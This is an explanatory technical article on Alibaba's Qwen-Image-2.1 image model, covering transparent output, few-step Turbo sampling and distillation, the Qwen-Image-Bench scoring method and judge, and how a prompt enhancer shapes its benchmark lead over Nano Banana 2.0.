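Qwen's original code is for images in general, so transparency may need particular wording or another setting. Unsloth's page for 2.1 has separate instructions for transparency. Image models sometimes paint the grey chequerboard that photo editors use to indicate transparency, so it is useful to check the result by running `image.getchannel("A").getextrema()`. This returns the lowest and highest alpha values, from 0 to 255. If both are 255, the image is completely opaque. If the image has no alpha channel, the command fails.

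### One image or several layers?

Qwen-Image-2.1 most likely returns one RGBA image per result, not a stack of layers. Qwen's code for Qwen-Image-Layered lets the user set the number of layers and saves the first result as several PNG files. In the code for Turbo, the first result is a single picture. This isn't conclusive because the Turbo code doesn't request transparency, but TechNode and the Diffusers release notes also mention only transparent images or RGBA output.

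Designers use "layer" for any transparent picture that they place over another, so a single RGBA image from 2.1 can be a layer in a poster even though the model didn't split the poster into layers.

A user could build a stack of layers with 2.1 by extracting the subjects one at a time and then asking for the empty background. But each run redraws its part of the picture independently, so the layers might not align or reproduce the original when combined. Qwen-Image-Layered was trained on complete stacks, which makes it better suited to separating a finished design into layers.

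### Alpha quality

Demonstrations show transparent images from Qwen-Image-2.1, but there are no confirmed measurements of their alpha quality. The Crello and AIM-500 scores are for Qwen-Image-Layered, which has a different generator and is based on an older autoencoder.

Extraction would be the easiest task to measure, because a test could use photographs with known alpha channels. A picture generated from text has no correct version to compare it with, so people or a judge model would have to look for halos and missing shadows. Users can check for these flaws by placing the picture on black, on white and on a bright colour. A dark fringe that is invisible on black will stand out on white.

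## Sampling in forty steps, and the eight-step Turbo model

Qwen-Image-2.1 takes forty denoising steps to make a picture, and Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo takes eight. The number of steps is a setting, so anyone can run the base model with eight, but the pictures will usually be worse. Turbo has different weights, trained to take longer steps.

### Why long steps go wrong

On its way from noise to picture, a latent is a mixture:

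xₜ = (1 − t)x + tξ

Here x is the clean latent and ξ is the noise. For one picture and one draw of noise, this path is a straight line, and a program given both ends could cover it in a single step. But the network predicts an average over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy latent. This average changes as the latent gets clearer, so the path followed in sampling bends. Each denoising step moves straight in the direction predicted at its start, so longer steps stray further from the path.

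A picture with a single pixel is enough to show the effect. Suppose the pixel is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, and the noise follows a standard bell curve. The average of the pictures that fit the current mixture is then

m = tanh((1 − t)xₜ / t²)

and a step of length Δ moves the pixel part of the way towards that average:

xₜ₋Δ = xₜ + (Δ/t)(m − xₜ)

With very many steps, any positive starting value ends at 1, which is white. With few steps, the result depends on how close to zero the pixel starts:

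| Equal steps | Result from a start at 0.5 | Result from a start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single step gives mid-grey, a colour that no training picture contains. Eight steps are enough here because the only choice is between black and white. A real latent can hold a million values that have to fit together, and a thin pen stroke or a strand of hair may not take shape until late in sampling. Such details tend to blur or break first when the steps are too long.

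The steps don't have to be equal. A scheduler picks the values of t, and many schedulers place more of them near the noisy end, where the layout takes shape:

t′ = s·t / (1 + (s − 1)·t)

The constant s is called the flow shift. With s = 3, the times 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 become 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the last step covers half the distance. For 2.1, Unsloth advises Diffusers users to keep the scheduler settings that come with the model.

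### Guidance doubles the work

Several of Alibaba's 2025 models use classifier-free guidance, with its two passes per step, in Qwen's sample code. The table compares their settings with those for the newer models:

| Model | Steps | Guidance value | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 50 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 50 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 40 | 4.0 | 80 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 40 | 1.0 (off) | 40 |
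| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | 8 | Unconfirmed | 8 without guidance, 16 with it |

The generators of the first Qwen-Image and 2.1 do about the same amount of work per token, so the number of passes is a fair guide to computing time for pictures with equally many tokens. Most of the saving from 100 passes to 40 comes from dropping guidance. Going from fifty steps to forty saves only 20 passes. (Someone with two graphics cards can avoid some of the delay from guidance by running both passes at once, which a program named DiffSynth-Engine supports for the first Qwen-Image.)

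The settings for 2.1 are Unsloth's recommendations for Diffusers. Unsloth calls forty steps the Qwen and Diffusers baseline. It is unconfirmed whether Qwen itself recommends turning guidance off. With guidance off, the negative prompt has no effect, so a request to avoid blur or extra fingers has to go in the main prompt.

A model can run without guidance if training has already built in the effect. One way is to train a second network on pictures that the original made with guidance. *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model* applied this method to the first Qwen-Image, producing a version that runs without guidance. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba scored pictures made with guidance but adjusted only the prediction for the prompt, which could have pushed that prediction towards the guided one. Neither explanation has been confirmed for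 2.1.

For stable-diffusion.cpp, a program that can run 2.1 without Diffusers, Unsloth lists quite different settings of twenty steps and a guidance value of 6.0. At two passes per step, this also comes to forty passes, but each step is twice as long and the guidance heavily exaggerates the prompt's effect. These numbers come from the program's default and example, so they are weak evidence of what suits the model. If 2.1 already has guidance built in, adding more could produce garish colours.

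Settings can also distort test scores. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested 2.1 on GenEval2, a benchmark that checks whether pictures meet each requirement in a prompt. The model scored 13.3 out of 100, compared with about 33 for Qwen-Image-2512, although the researchers describe 2.1 as the stronger model. After 150 rounds of fine-tuning, it reached 40.4. Unsuitable sampler settings could explain the low starting score, but so could another problem in the test, and the settings used are unconfirmed.

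### The Turbo release

On 9 October 2026, gen-ai.news suggested interactive editors and large batches of pictures as Turbo's main uses. Someone using an editor may try ten versions of a prompt before settling on one, and waiting half a minute for each is tiresome.

Since Turbo shares the base model's architecture, it needs about as much memory at the same precision, and a single pass should take just as long. Turbo is faster only because it makes fewer passes. Qwen's page for Turbo has instructions on editing and aspect ratios, and demonstrations of portraits, people in motion, transparent images and posters.

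The page's code sample sets neither the number of steps nor the guidance value. Hugging Face shows the same code and prompt on Qwen's page for the first Qwen-Image, so the sample is evidently a generic template and not a recommendation for Turbo. Setting eight steps explicitly guards against the software defaulting to the base model's forty. Turbo's recommended guidance value and scheduler are unconfirmed.

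Alibaba sells access to Turbo through its Qianwen AI platform, which promotes the model for design, online shopping and content production, according to TMTPost's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台*. TMTPost says the weights were released with the platform's announcement on 11 October, but gen-ai.news had reported them two days earlier.

### How a student learns to take fewer steps

Distillation uses a slow model (the teacher) to train a fast one (the student). The simplest approach is to train the student on pictures the teacher makes. *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model* was trained this way on 16,000 pictures from the original, which took eight graphics processors about a day. It needs 15 passes instead of 80 and is about five times as fast. Its developers warn that quality may fall with fewer steps.

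Alibaba went further with 2.0. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a four-pass student trained by distribution matching distillation (DMD). DMD only requires the student's pictures as a whole to resemble the teacher's, so the same seed may give one cat from the teacher and a different one from the student, as long as both models draw the same range of cats. Some other methods instead train the student to follow the teacher's path from each starting noise to its picture. The Qwen team chose DMD because it had proved stable and had worked with several kinds of image model.

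The method relies on a quantity called the score:

s(xₜ, t, c) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ | c)

This is the direction in which a small change to the noisy latent xₜ would make it more probable, given the prompt or other condition c. A network that predicts v, the direction from picture to noise, also supplies the score, because the two are related by

s = −(xₜ + (1 − t)v) / t

DMD compares two scores. The teacher provides s_real, which points towards latents that are likely among its own pictures. An auxiliary network provides s_fake, which does the same for the student's pictures. One round of training works like this:

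1. The student G, with weights θ, turns random noise ε and a condition c into a clean latent, x_θ = G_θ(ε, c). This can be the final result or a prediction made partway through the student's few steps.
2. The program adds fresh noise ξ at a random level t, so that xₜ = (1 − t)x_θ + tξ.
3. The teacher and the auxiliary network each compute a score for xₜ.
4. The program changes the student's weights to move x_θ towards what is likelier for the teacher and away from what is likelier for the student.
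5. The auxiliary network trains on the student's latest pictures, since its score would otherwise be out of date.

The gradient for the student is

∇_θ ℓ = E[(s_fake(xₜ, t, c) − s_real(xₜ, t, c)) ∇_θ x_θ]

E is the average over conditions, noise and noise levels, and ∇_θ x_θ measures how the student's output changes with its weights. Training updates the weights against the gradient, which moves the output in the direction s_real − s_fake.

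Suppose one number in the noisy latent averages 3 for the teacher and 1 for the student, and both follow a bell curve with a variance of 4. The score of a bell curve is (mean − x)/variance. At x = 2, s_real is 0.25 and s_fake is −0.25, so s_real − s_fake is 0.5 and the student's number rises. Once the averages match, the difference is zero and the number is no longer pushed.

The auxiliary network helps keep the student's pictures varied. With the teacher's score alone, every picture would drift towards the most typical one. If both averages are 3 but the student's variance is only 1, its pictures are too alike. At x = 4, s_real is −0.25, which alone would pull the number back towards 3. But s_fake is −1, so s_real − s_fake is 0.75 and the number moves away from the average.

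This protection is incomplete because the program computes both scores only at noisy versions of pictures that the student generates. If the student has stopped generating some rare kind of picture, little in this process will bring it back. Methods of this kind are therefore known to risk losing variety, even though the formula works against it.

The Qwen team reports that its four-pass student produces pictures comparable to those from the forty-step teacher. It supports this with selected portraits, landscapes and natural scenes, but gives no scores. The comparison is slightly unclear because the team names the base version of 2.0 as the teacher, while the forty-step pictures come from the version after reinforcement learning. Alibaba lists text rendering among the abilities that distillation should preserve, but its description of the comparison doesn't mention any pictures with text.

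Whether Alibaba used DMD for Turbo is unconfirmed. gen-ai.news attributes Turbo's speed to step distillation, a general term that covers several methods. DMD is a reasonable guess given Alibaba's work on 2.0. NVIDIA's *Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026), which describes a few-step model based on the first Qwen-Image, cites a paper on an improved version of DMD, and Baidu used DMD together with reinforcement learning for the eight-step *ERNIE-Image-Turbo*. Alibaba may have chosen eight passes for 2.1 instead of four to keep more detail, but this is also a guess.

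### What Turbo may lose

No confirmed measurements compare Turbo's pictures with the base model's. The most useful parallel is probably Baidu's model, which also takes eight steps and has a fifty-step original. Baidu tested both on GenEval, an older benchmark that checks simple facts about a picture, such as how many objects it contains. These are the scores without prompt rewriting, where 1 is perfect:

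| Test | ERNIE-Image, 50 steps | ERNIE-Image-Turbo, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Two objects | 0.9596 | 0.9621 |
| Counting | 0.7781 | 0.7906 |
| Colours | 0.9282 | 0.9202 |
| Position | 0.8550 | 0.7975 |
| Attribute binding | 0.7925 | 0.7300 |
| **Overall** | **0.8856** | **0.8667** |

The fast model scores about 2 points lower overall, but the drop is uneven. It is just as good at including the right objects, but about 6 points worse at putting them in the right places and at giving each object its own attributes, as in "a red cup and a blue book". Baidu also claims better aesthetics for the fast model, so someone choosing by overall appearance might prefer it and not notice that the cup and the book have swapped colours. Some of the change may come from the reinforcement learning rather than the smaller number of steps.

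If Turbo behaves similarly, it should do well with a single subject and less well with crowded scenes. Text could suffer more, since a slightly misplaced stroke can turn one Chinese character into another, but GenEval doesn't test long or small text. Details can also take time to get right. Wuli Team's *Qwen-Image-2512-Turbo-LoRA* (2026) is a small set of added weights that lets Qwen-Image-2512 run in four or eight steps. The team says it matches the original's quality, but they were already on a third version by 8 January 2026, with further improvements to colour and detail.

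Editing fidelity is harder to predict. Most of the edited picture comes from the source, so the model has fewer possibilities to average over, and long steps should do less harm to the unchanged areas. But a distilled model can lose an ability that its training doesn't cover, and NVIDIA lists image editing as outside the intended scope of its few-step model. Alibaba offers Turbo for editing, but it is unconfirmed how well Turbo preserves faces, labels and backgrounds compared with the base model.

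Users can compare the two models by running each prompt through both with perhaps twenty seeds and counting the misspelt words or swapped colours. One picture from each model with the same seed is not enough to judge by, because Turbo may draw something different but equally valid. Viewing Turbo's twenty pictures side by side will also show whether it keeps repeating the same face or composition.

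### Why it may not be five times as fast

Turbo's speed relative to the base model is also unconfirmed. For the base model, Martindale reported less than 30 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090. The total time is roughly

T = F + N·p

where N is the number of passes, p is the time for each pass, and F is everything that happens once per picture. F includes running the text encoder, encoding any source pictures and decoding the result. On a small graphics card, it may also include moving the text encoder out of memory to make room for the generator. Turbo changes only N.

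If a picture takes 30 seconds and F, the time spent outside the forty passes, is 4 seconds, each pass takes 0.65 seconds. Turbo would need 4 + 8 × 0.65 = 9.2 seconds, making it 3.3 times as fast. If F were 10 of the 30 seconds, Turbo would take 14 seconds and be only about twice as fast.

Reference images reduce Turbo's advantage further. Version 2.1 processes them only in the first step and then reuses the stored results, so the first step takes much more computation than the others, and Turbo still has to run it. If Turbo uses the same cache, going from forty steps to eight cuts the number of tokens processed by a factor of 4.9 with a prompt alone, 4.5 with one reference and 2.8 with ten, based on the token counts assumed earlier for a square 2K picture.

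Speed-ups reported for other Qwen models can also mislead. Wuli Team claims that its add-on makes Qwen-Image-2512 more than 20 times as fast, but a factor of two comes from removing guidance, which 2.1 already runs without in Diffusers. The claim also fits the four-step setting better than the eight-step one, since cutting 100 passes to 8 is only a 12.5-fold reduction.

The base model might also become faster without distillation. Qwen's project page lists LeMiCa, a method from a China Unicom research institute that reuses results between steps and makes the first Qwen-Image nearly three times as fast. Such a method would probably speed up Turbo much less, because Turbo's eight steps are larger and consecutive results have less in common.

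## How Qwen-Image-Bench scores a model

Alibaba compares its image models with rivals such as Nano Banana 2.0 on Qwen-Image-Bench, its own benchmark for generating images from text. The company has released the prompts and the AI model that judges the images. Li, Hu and colleagues presented the benchmark in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), four months before the release of Qwen-Image-2.1, and plan to extend it to editing.

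### The prompts

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, each in a Chinese and an English version. Half are short and half are long, divided at 70 characters in Chinese and 235 in English. Each model generates images from all the prompts in both languages and gets a separate total score for each language.

For each prompt, Li and colleagues picked at least three facets, or specific things to check, from a list of 56. Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2, then drafted the prompt in both languages and noted how it would test each facet. Professional artists threw out drafts that were trivial or ambiguous and rewrote weak ones. For the long prompts, a language model added detail that could cover up to five more facets.

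*Beyond Basic Generation*, an article on the benchmark by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gives some example prompts. One asks for a screenshot of a pixel-art role-playing game with a fountain, a weapon shop, an inn and three characters, plus a readable display of the player's health and gold in the upper left corner. This prompt tests seven facets, including text accuracy and object position. Another describes a stylist pinning a cape onto a fashion model backstage at a show. The hands have to touch the fabric believably, and the reflection in the mirror has to be plausible.

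### Five pillars and 56 facets

The facets belong to 23 sub-capabilities, which in turn belong to five pillars:

| Pillar | Sub-capabilities | Facets | Example of a facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 6 | Edge Clarity: outlines are sharp |
| Aesthetics | 6 | 6 | Style Control: the picture has the requested artistic style |
| Alignment | 5 | 16 | Quantity: the number of objects matches the prompt |
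| Real-world Fidelity | 3 | 8 | Temporal Characteristics: clothing and technology suit the historical period |
| Creative Generation | 6 | 20 | Text Accuracy: lettering is legible and correctly spelt |

Li and colleagues added the last two pillars because they found that older benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Their results for 18 models support this. The variance in scores was more than eleven times as high on Creative Generation as on Quality, and Text Accuracy separated the models more than any other facet.

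### The judge

The judge, Q-Judger, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that accepts text and images. It assesses one pillar at a time, using the prompt, the picture and a checklist of the pillar's facets. It reasons in writing, then marks each facet "fail", "pass", "excel" or "not applicable". "Fail" means a clear defect, "pass" means no visible defect, and "excel" requires something exceptionally well done.

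Alibaba trained the judge on more than 130,000 pairs of prompts and pictures that people had rated. The raters were 80 art-school graduates with backgrounds in photography, directing or fine arts. At least three of them reviewed each picture, without knowing which model had made it.

Many benchmarks skip this training and use a general-purpose AI model as the judge. Li and colleagues criticise UniGenBench++, for example, for using Google's Gemini 2.5 both to score pictures and to label the training data for a reward model, because any bias in Gemini then affects every later score. Human labels reduce this problem, although a judge may still keep some biases of the model it was fine-tuned from.

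### From verdicts to a total

A fail is worth 0 points, a pass 60 and an excel 100. For each picture, the program averages the facets within each sub-capability, then the sub-capabilities within each pillar, then the pillars. It leaves out anything that doesn't apply.

Suppose a prompt asks for a woodcut of three foxes to the left of a well:

- **Quality** has one relevant sub-capability, Detail. The picture looks natural enough (60) and its edges are excellent (100), so the pillar score is 80.
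- **Aesthetics** has one relevant facet, the woodcut style, which gets a pass. The pillar score is 60.
- **Alignment** has two relevant sub-capabilities. The picture shows four foxes instead of three (0), but the layout is excellent (100). The pillar score is 50.

The total is (80 + 60 + 50) / 3 = 63.3. A model's total for one language is the average over all the prompts.

Averaging in stages gives some facets much more weight than others. In a sample on Qwen's page for the judge, a picture is rated "excel" for material texture and resolution, and "pass" for the other four facets of Quality. A plain average of the six would be 73.3, but the pillar score is 80 because resolution is the only facet in its sub-capability and so counts for a third of the pillar.

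If all 56 facets applied to a picture, resolution would make up 1/15 of the total and Text Accuracy 1/120. Few pictures involve every facet, so the real weights vary by prompt.

Models score almost the same on some of the heavily weighted items. The Real-world Fidelity pillar has three sub-capabilities: fairness, safety and world knowledge. Nearly every model scores about 60 on the first two. If all five pillars and all three sub-capabilities apply, a model that improves its world knowledge score by 15 points gains 5 points in the pillar and 1 point in the total. Two models with similar totals can therefore differ widely in one skill.

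The value of a pass also affects close rankings. Li and colleagues chose 60 instead of 50 because they consider the step from unacceptable to acceptable more important than the step from acceptable to excellent. This favours consistent models over erratic ones. For example, if all facets have equal weight, a model that fails 20% of them, passes 60% and excels at 20% scores 56.0, while one that fails 25%, passes 49% and excels at 26% scores 55.4. If a pass were worth 50, the second model would lead by 50.5 to 50.0.

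The totals also can't be read like school marks, even though 60 means a pass. With Chinese prompts, the best of the 18 models averaged only 20.9 on Anatomical Fidelity, so the judge must have failed at least 65% of the pictures to which it applied this facet. Yet human experts gave the same model 9.19 out of 10 for Aesthetics, the pillar that includes anatomy. One reason may be that the facet requires realistic pores and fine lines as well as correct proportions.

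### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, Li and colleagues had senior experts rate the 18 models' pictures from 1 to 10 on each pillar. They then compared the experts' ranking of the models with the judge's, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, so

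ρ = 1 − 6·74 / (18 × 323) = 0.92

With English prompts, the correlation is 0.90. For single pillars it lies between 0.86 and 0.92.

These correlations are high mostly because of the large differences between good and poor models. The totals with Chinese prompts run from 48.2 to 64.7, so a judge can get a high correlation by sorting the models roughly into strong, middling and weak. If the judge swapped two neighbouring models that it had ranked exactly as the experts did, the correlation would fall by only 0.002.

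The published scores make it possible to check close rivals directly, by counting how often the judge and the experts disagreed about which of two models was better:

| Gap between the judge's totals | Disagreements, Chinese prompts | Disagreements, English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 4 of 13 pairs | 3 of 15 pairs |
| 1 point or more | 10 of 140 pairs | 13 of 138 pairs |

For models less than a point apart, the judge and the experts disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, compared with 8% of the others. Guessing would give 50%, so a small lead is some evidence, but not much. (There are only 28 close pairs in the table, and many of the same models appear in both languages.)

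The experts sometimes saw a clear gap between these rivals. With Chinese prompts, the judge put OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 0.2 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro, but the experts gave the Google model 8.63 and the OpenAI model only 7.43. Even larger leads can be wrong. With English prompts, the judge put FLUX 2 Max 4.8 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512, but the experts preferred the Alibaba model.

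A model's score also depends on chance, because a new seed gives a new picture. The judge's settings are fixed to make its verdicts reproducible, but the pictures still vary. If the totals for individual pictures have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 1,000 pictures has a standard error of 15/√1,000, or about 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.7, or somewhat less if both score low on the same prompts, so a lead of half a point could easily be due to chance. The 15 points is an assumption, but the true standard deviation would have to be much smaller to make such a lead convincing.

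Li and colleagues' test compares rankings of whole models and doesn't show how often the judge is right about a single facet. Other benchmarks have checked this for their own judges. In *MDMR-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 85.3% of 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.642, implying that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement.

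*KnowVis* (2026), which tests image models' knowledge of the world, compared its judge's checklist answers with human labels for 480 pictures. People confirmed 92% of the judge's positive answers (precision), and the judge matched 80% of people's positive answers (recall). Many judging errors cancel out when scores are averaged over a thousand prompts, but errors that consistently favour one model's style do not.

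Replacing the judge can also shift the scores without changing the order. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating text in images, used two Qwen models as judges. Both ranked four systems in the same order as people did, but switching judges changed a system's score by up to 2.34 points. In *KnowVis*, no model moved more than two places in the ranking under a different judge.

### Alibaba's conflict of interest

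Alibaba wrote the test, trained the judge and sells some of the models that the test ranks. Of the 38 people named on the benchmark paper, 30 are also named on the Qwen-Image-2.0 report. The benchmark's team chose the facets, how much each one counts and what a pass is worth, and any of these choices could favour the strengths of Alibaba's own models.

A more serious concern is that, after publication, developers can use the benchmark's scores to improve their models. Li and colleagues recommend this use, calling the benchmark a "trustworthy optimization signal", but its judge is only a substitute for human taste. If the judge slightly overrated strong contrast, a generator trained on the judge's scores would learn to make high-contrast pictures, and its score would rise even if people liked the pictures no better. Comparing it with a rival that had not trained against this judge would then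 be unfair.

Developers typically save many versions of a model during development, and choosing the one that scores highest for release can inflate the score even if they never trained on it. If they test twenty equally good versions, and random error moves each score by about half a point, the highest score will be about 0.9 points too high on average, which is more than the lead Alibaba reported over Nano Banana 2.0. It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba used the judge to train Qwen-Image-2.1 or to choose the released version.

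There are several good replies to the charge of bias. The judge learned from people who didn't know which model had made each picture, so they couldn't knowingly favour Alibaba's. Outsiders can also repeat the test, since the prompts are public and Qwen offers the judge's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. (They need substantial hardware, because 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each.)

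In the first results, Alibaba's best entry, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth with both Chinese and English prompts, behind two models from OpenAI and two from Google. The experts also placed it fifth. They ranked Qwen-Image-2512 eighth, but the judge ranked it twelfth with Chinese prompts and fourteenth with English ones. If the judge strongly preferred Alibaba's pictures, it should have ranked that model higher than the experts did.

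Qwen models don't seem to show bias towards their own family when judging other benchmarks either. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark for visual metaphors, scored five image models with Qwen3.5-27B and then again with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both judges produced the same ranking, with the original Qwen-Image in last place.

This is fairly strong evidence that Alibaba didn't rig the benchmark in May. It is much weaker evidence that 2.1's score is fair, because Alibaba could have tuned the model to the test in the four months before its September release. Outsiders can run the released judge on 2.1's pictures to check Alibaba's figures, but a model tuned to the judge would get the same inflated score. A better check would be for people to compare 2.1's pictures with a rival's, without knowing which is which, on prompts that neither developer has seen.

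## How Qwen-Image-2.1 compares with Nano Banana 2.0 and other models

In Alibaba's launch chart, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 60.28 on Qwen-Image-Bench, just ahead of Nano Banana 2.0 (59.82) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 (59.65), as 机器之心 reported. But a prompt enhancer almost certainly raised that score. With the benchmark's prompts as written, Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 54.36, which is 5.46 points below Nano Banana 2.0.

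*Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reported the lower score in October, the month after the release. The paper presents an enhancer for 2.1 in two sizes. Anyone can download the smaller one, which has 9 billion parameters, but Alibaba keeps the 397-billion-parameter one for internal use. With the smaller enhancer, 2.1 scored 60.28, the same as in the launch chart. Alibaba therefore very likely used this enhancer for the chart, though this is unconfirmed.

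机器之心 found the score of 60.28 remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter generator but didn't mention that the system also used an enhancer. The full system has about 24 billion parameters, including the text encoder, the autoencoder and the enhancer.

### A lead of less than half a point

The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results for 2.1 with Li and colleagues' original benchmark results from May 2026. It shows ten of the possible entries.

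| Model | Overall | Creative Generation | Alignment | Aesthetics | Real-world Fidelity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 75.23 | 65.85 | 67.53 | 57.38 | 58.65 |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1, 397B enhancer** | **62.17** | 70.89 | 62.63 | 64.50 | 55.57 | 57.95 |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1, 9B enhancer** | **60.28** | 66.36 | 60.72 | 62.48 | 54.47 | 57.28 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 59.82 | 67.05 | 62.40 | 61.08 | 54.28 | 54.77 |
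| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 66.35 | 61.72 | 60.88 | 53.95 | 55.14 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 66.23 | 61.25 | 60.26 | 54.07 | 55.67 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 57.84 | 64.94 | 59.28 | 58.67 | 51.83 | 54.39 |
| **Qwen-Image-2.1, no enhancer** | **54.36** | 54.47 | 54.59 | 54.47 | 51.38 | 55.09 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 52.06 | 50.19 | 52.72 | 54.74 | 47.00 | 51.76 |
| Qwen-Image | 49.23 | 47.30 | 50.72 | 52.25 | 43.16 | 48.44 |

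The May results are for Chinese prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't state which language they used, but their scores for eight rival models exactly match those Li and colleagues gave for Chinese, so the scores for 2.1 are presumably for Chinese too. With English prompts, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swap places, and 2.1's score is unconfirmed.

The matching figures also mean that Alibaba reused the rivals' May scores instead of retesting their models. Google and OpenAI can change their hosted models at any time, so a new test in September might have given slightly different results.

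Qwen-Image-2.1 leads Nano Banana 2.0 by 0.46 points, which is less than the median gap of 0.62 between neighbouring models in the full May table. The 18 models in that table score from 48.19 to 64.69. Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro are within 0.37 points of each other, so 2.1 has joined a group of models with nearly equal scores. Its lead could also be due to chance, as calculated earlier.

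GPT Image 2 is clearly better, scoring 4.41 points higher than 2.1 with the smaller enhancer. Its advantage is largest in Creative Generation (8.87 points), which includes text rendering and graphic design, and smallest in Quality (1.37 points). Martindale's headline called 2.1 competitive with OpenAI's image models, which is true of GPT Image 1.5 but not of GPT Image 2. Newer models may also be ahead, but scores on this benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 are unconfirmed.

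Qwen-Image-2.1's small lead over Nano Banana 2.0 comes from two of the five pillars, Quality and Aesthetics. With the 9B enhancer, it is 2.51 points ahead in Quality and 1.40 ahead in Aesthetics. The two models are practically level in Real-world Fidelity, while 2.1 is 0.69 points behind in Creative Generation and 1.68 behind in Alignment, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Nano Banana 2.0 might therefore still be better for prompts with exact requirements, such as exactly three foxes to the left of a well.

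### Is it fair to use a prompt enhancer?

The enhancer itself is legitimate. Anyone with enough memory can run it, and Google and OpenAI may also expand prompts on their servers before generating images. If they do, giving Qwen-Image-2.1 the benchmark's unexpanded prompts would put it at a disadvantage. It is unconfirmed whether the rivals' scores include such rewriting.

The launch score is therefore a reasonable comparison of complete systems, but it is misleading as evidence of what a 7-billion-parameter generator can do by itself. Qwen-Image-2.1 "beats Nano Banana 2.0" only when the generator and enhancer are used together, and even then the result is closer to a tie than a win. With the 397B enhancer, 2.1 leads by 2.35 points overall and is ahead in all five pillars. This is more convincing, but people who download 2.1 can't get this enhancer, and it is unconfirmed whether Alibaba's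 paid service uses it.

Alibaba's previous model, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, scored 57.84 in May. Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 2.44 points higher with the 9B enhancer and 3.48 points lower without it. Here too, it is unclear whether Alibaba's service rewrote the prompts for 2.0 Pro. If it did, the comparison with the enhancer is fairer; otherwise, the older model is better at turning a plain request into a good picture.

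### How much rewriting changes the score

The 9B enhancer raises Qwen-Image-2.1's total score by 5.92 points, about thirteen times the model's lead over Nano Banana 2.0. Creative Generation gains the most (11.89 points), followed by Aesthetics (8.01), Alignment (6.13), Real-world Fidelity (3.09) and Quality (2.19).

This pattern makes sense because an enhancer can decide the wording and layout of an infographic but can do little about a blurred edge, which depends on the generator and the autoencoder. The more detailed scores also fit this explanation, as Lighting, which a prompt can easily specify, rises by 11.39 points and Detail by only 3.03.

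Zhang and colleagues also tried other enhancers with the same generator:

| Enhancer | Qwen-Image-2.1's score | Lead over Nano Banana 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.36 | −5.46 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-7B | 55.96 | −3.86 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-32B | 57.13 | −2.69 |
| ERNIE-Image-PE | 58.70 | −1.12 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.59 | −0.23 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein PE | 59.90 | +0.08 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.04 | +0.22 |
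| GPT-5.5 | 60.10 | +0.28 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-9B | 60.28 | +0.46 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-397B | 62.17 | +2.35 |

The researchers gave the general-purpose language models Qwen-3.8-Max, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 the same instructions as Alibaba's enhancers. 2.1 ranks above or below Nano Banana 2.0 depending on the choice between them, which is another reason not to put much weight on the ranking. The table suggests that a good chatbot with suitable instructions is almost as useful as the specialized 9B model.

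A poor enhancer can lower Qwen-Image-2.1's score. Zhang and colleagues trained enhancers of different sizes on the same 50,000 examples. The model scored 49.56 with the smallest enhancer (2 billion parameters), nearly 5 points lower than with no enhancer, and 59.86 with the largest.

In another experiment, they kept the size at 9 billion parameters and varied the level of detail in the training captions. The scores, from the sparsest captions to the densest, were 44.65, 51.36, 55.39 and 57.31. The two sparsest versions also did worse than the original prompts. Half of the benchmark's prompts are long, and an enhancer that has learned to write short descriptions probably leaves out things the user asked for.

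The style of the rewritten prompt also matters. Like the enhancer for 2.0, the new ones were trained on detailed captions of existing pictures. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the 397B enhancer on prompts that a language model had expanded, 2.1 scored 59.86 rather than 61.52. One likely reason is that the generator was also trained on picture captions, so prompts that resemble captions are closer to its training data.

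Reinforcement learning added another 0.65 points, but only when the judge compared all the candidate pictures for a request. Scoring each picture separately lowered the result slightly, to 61.36.

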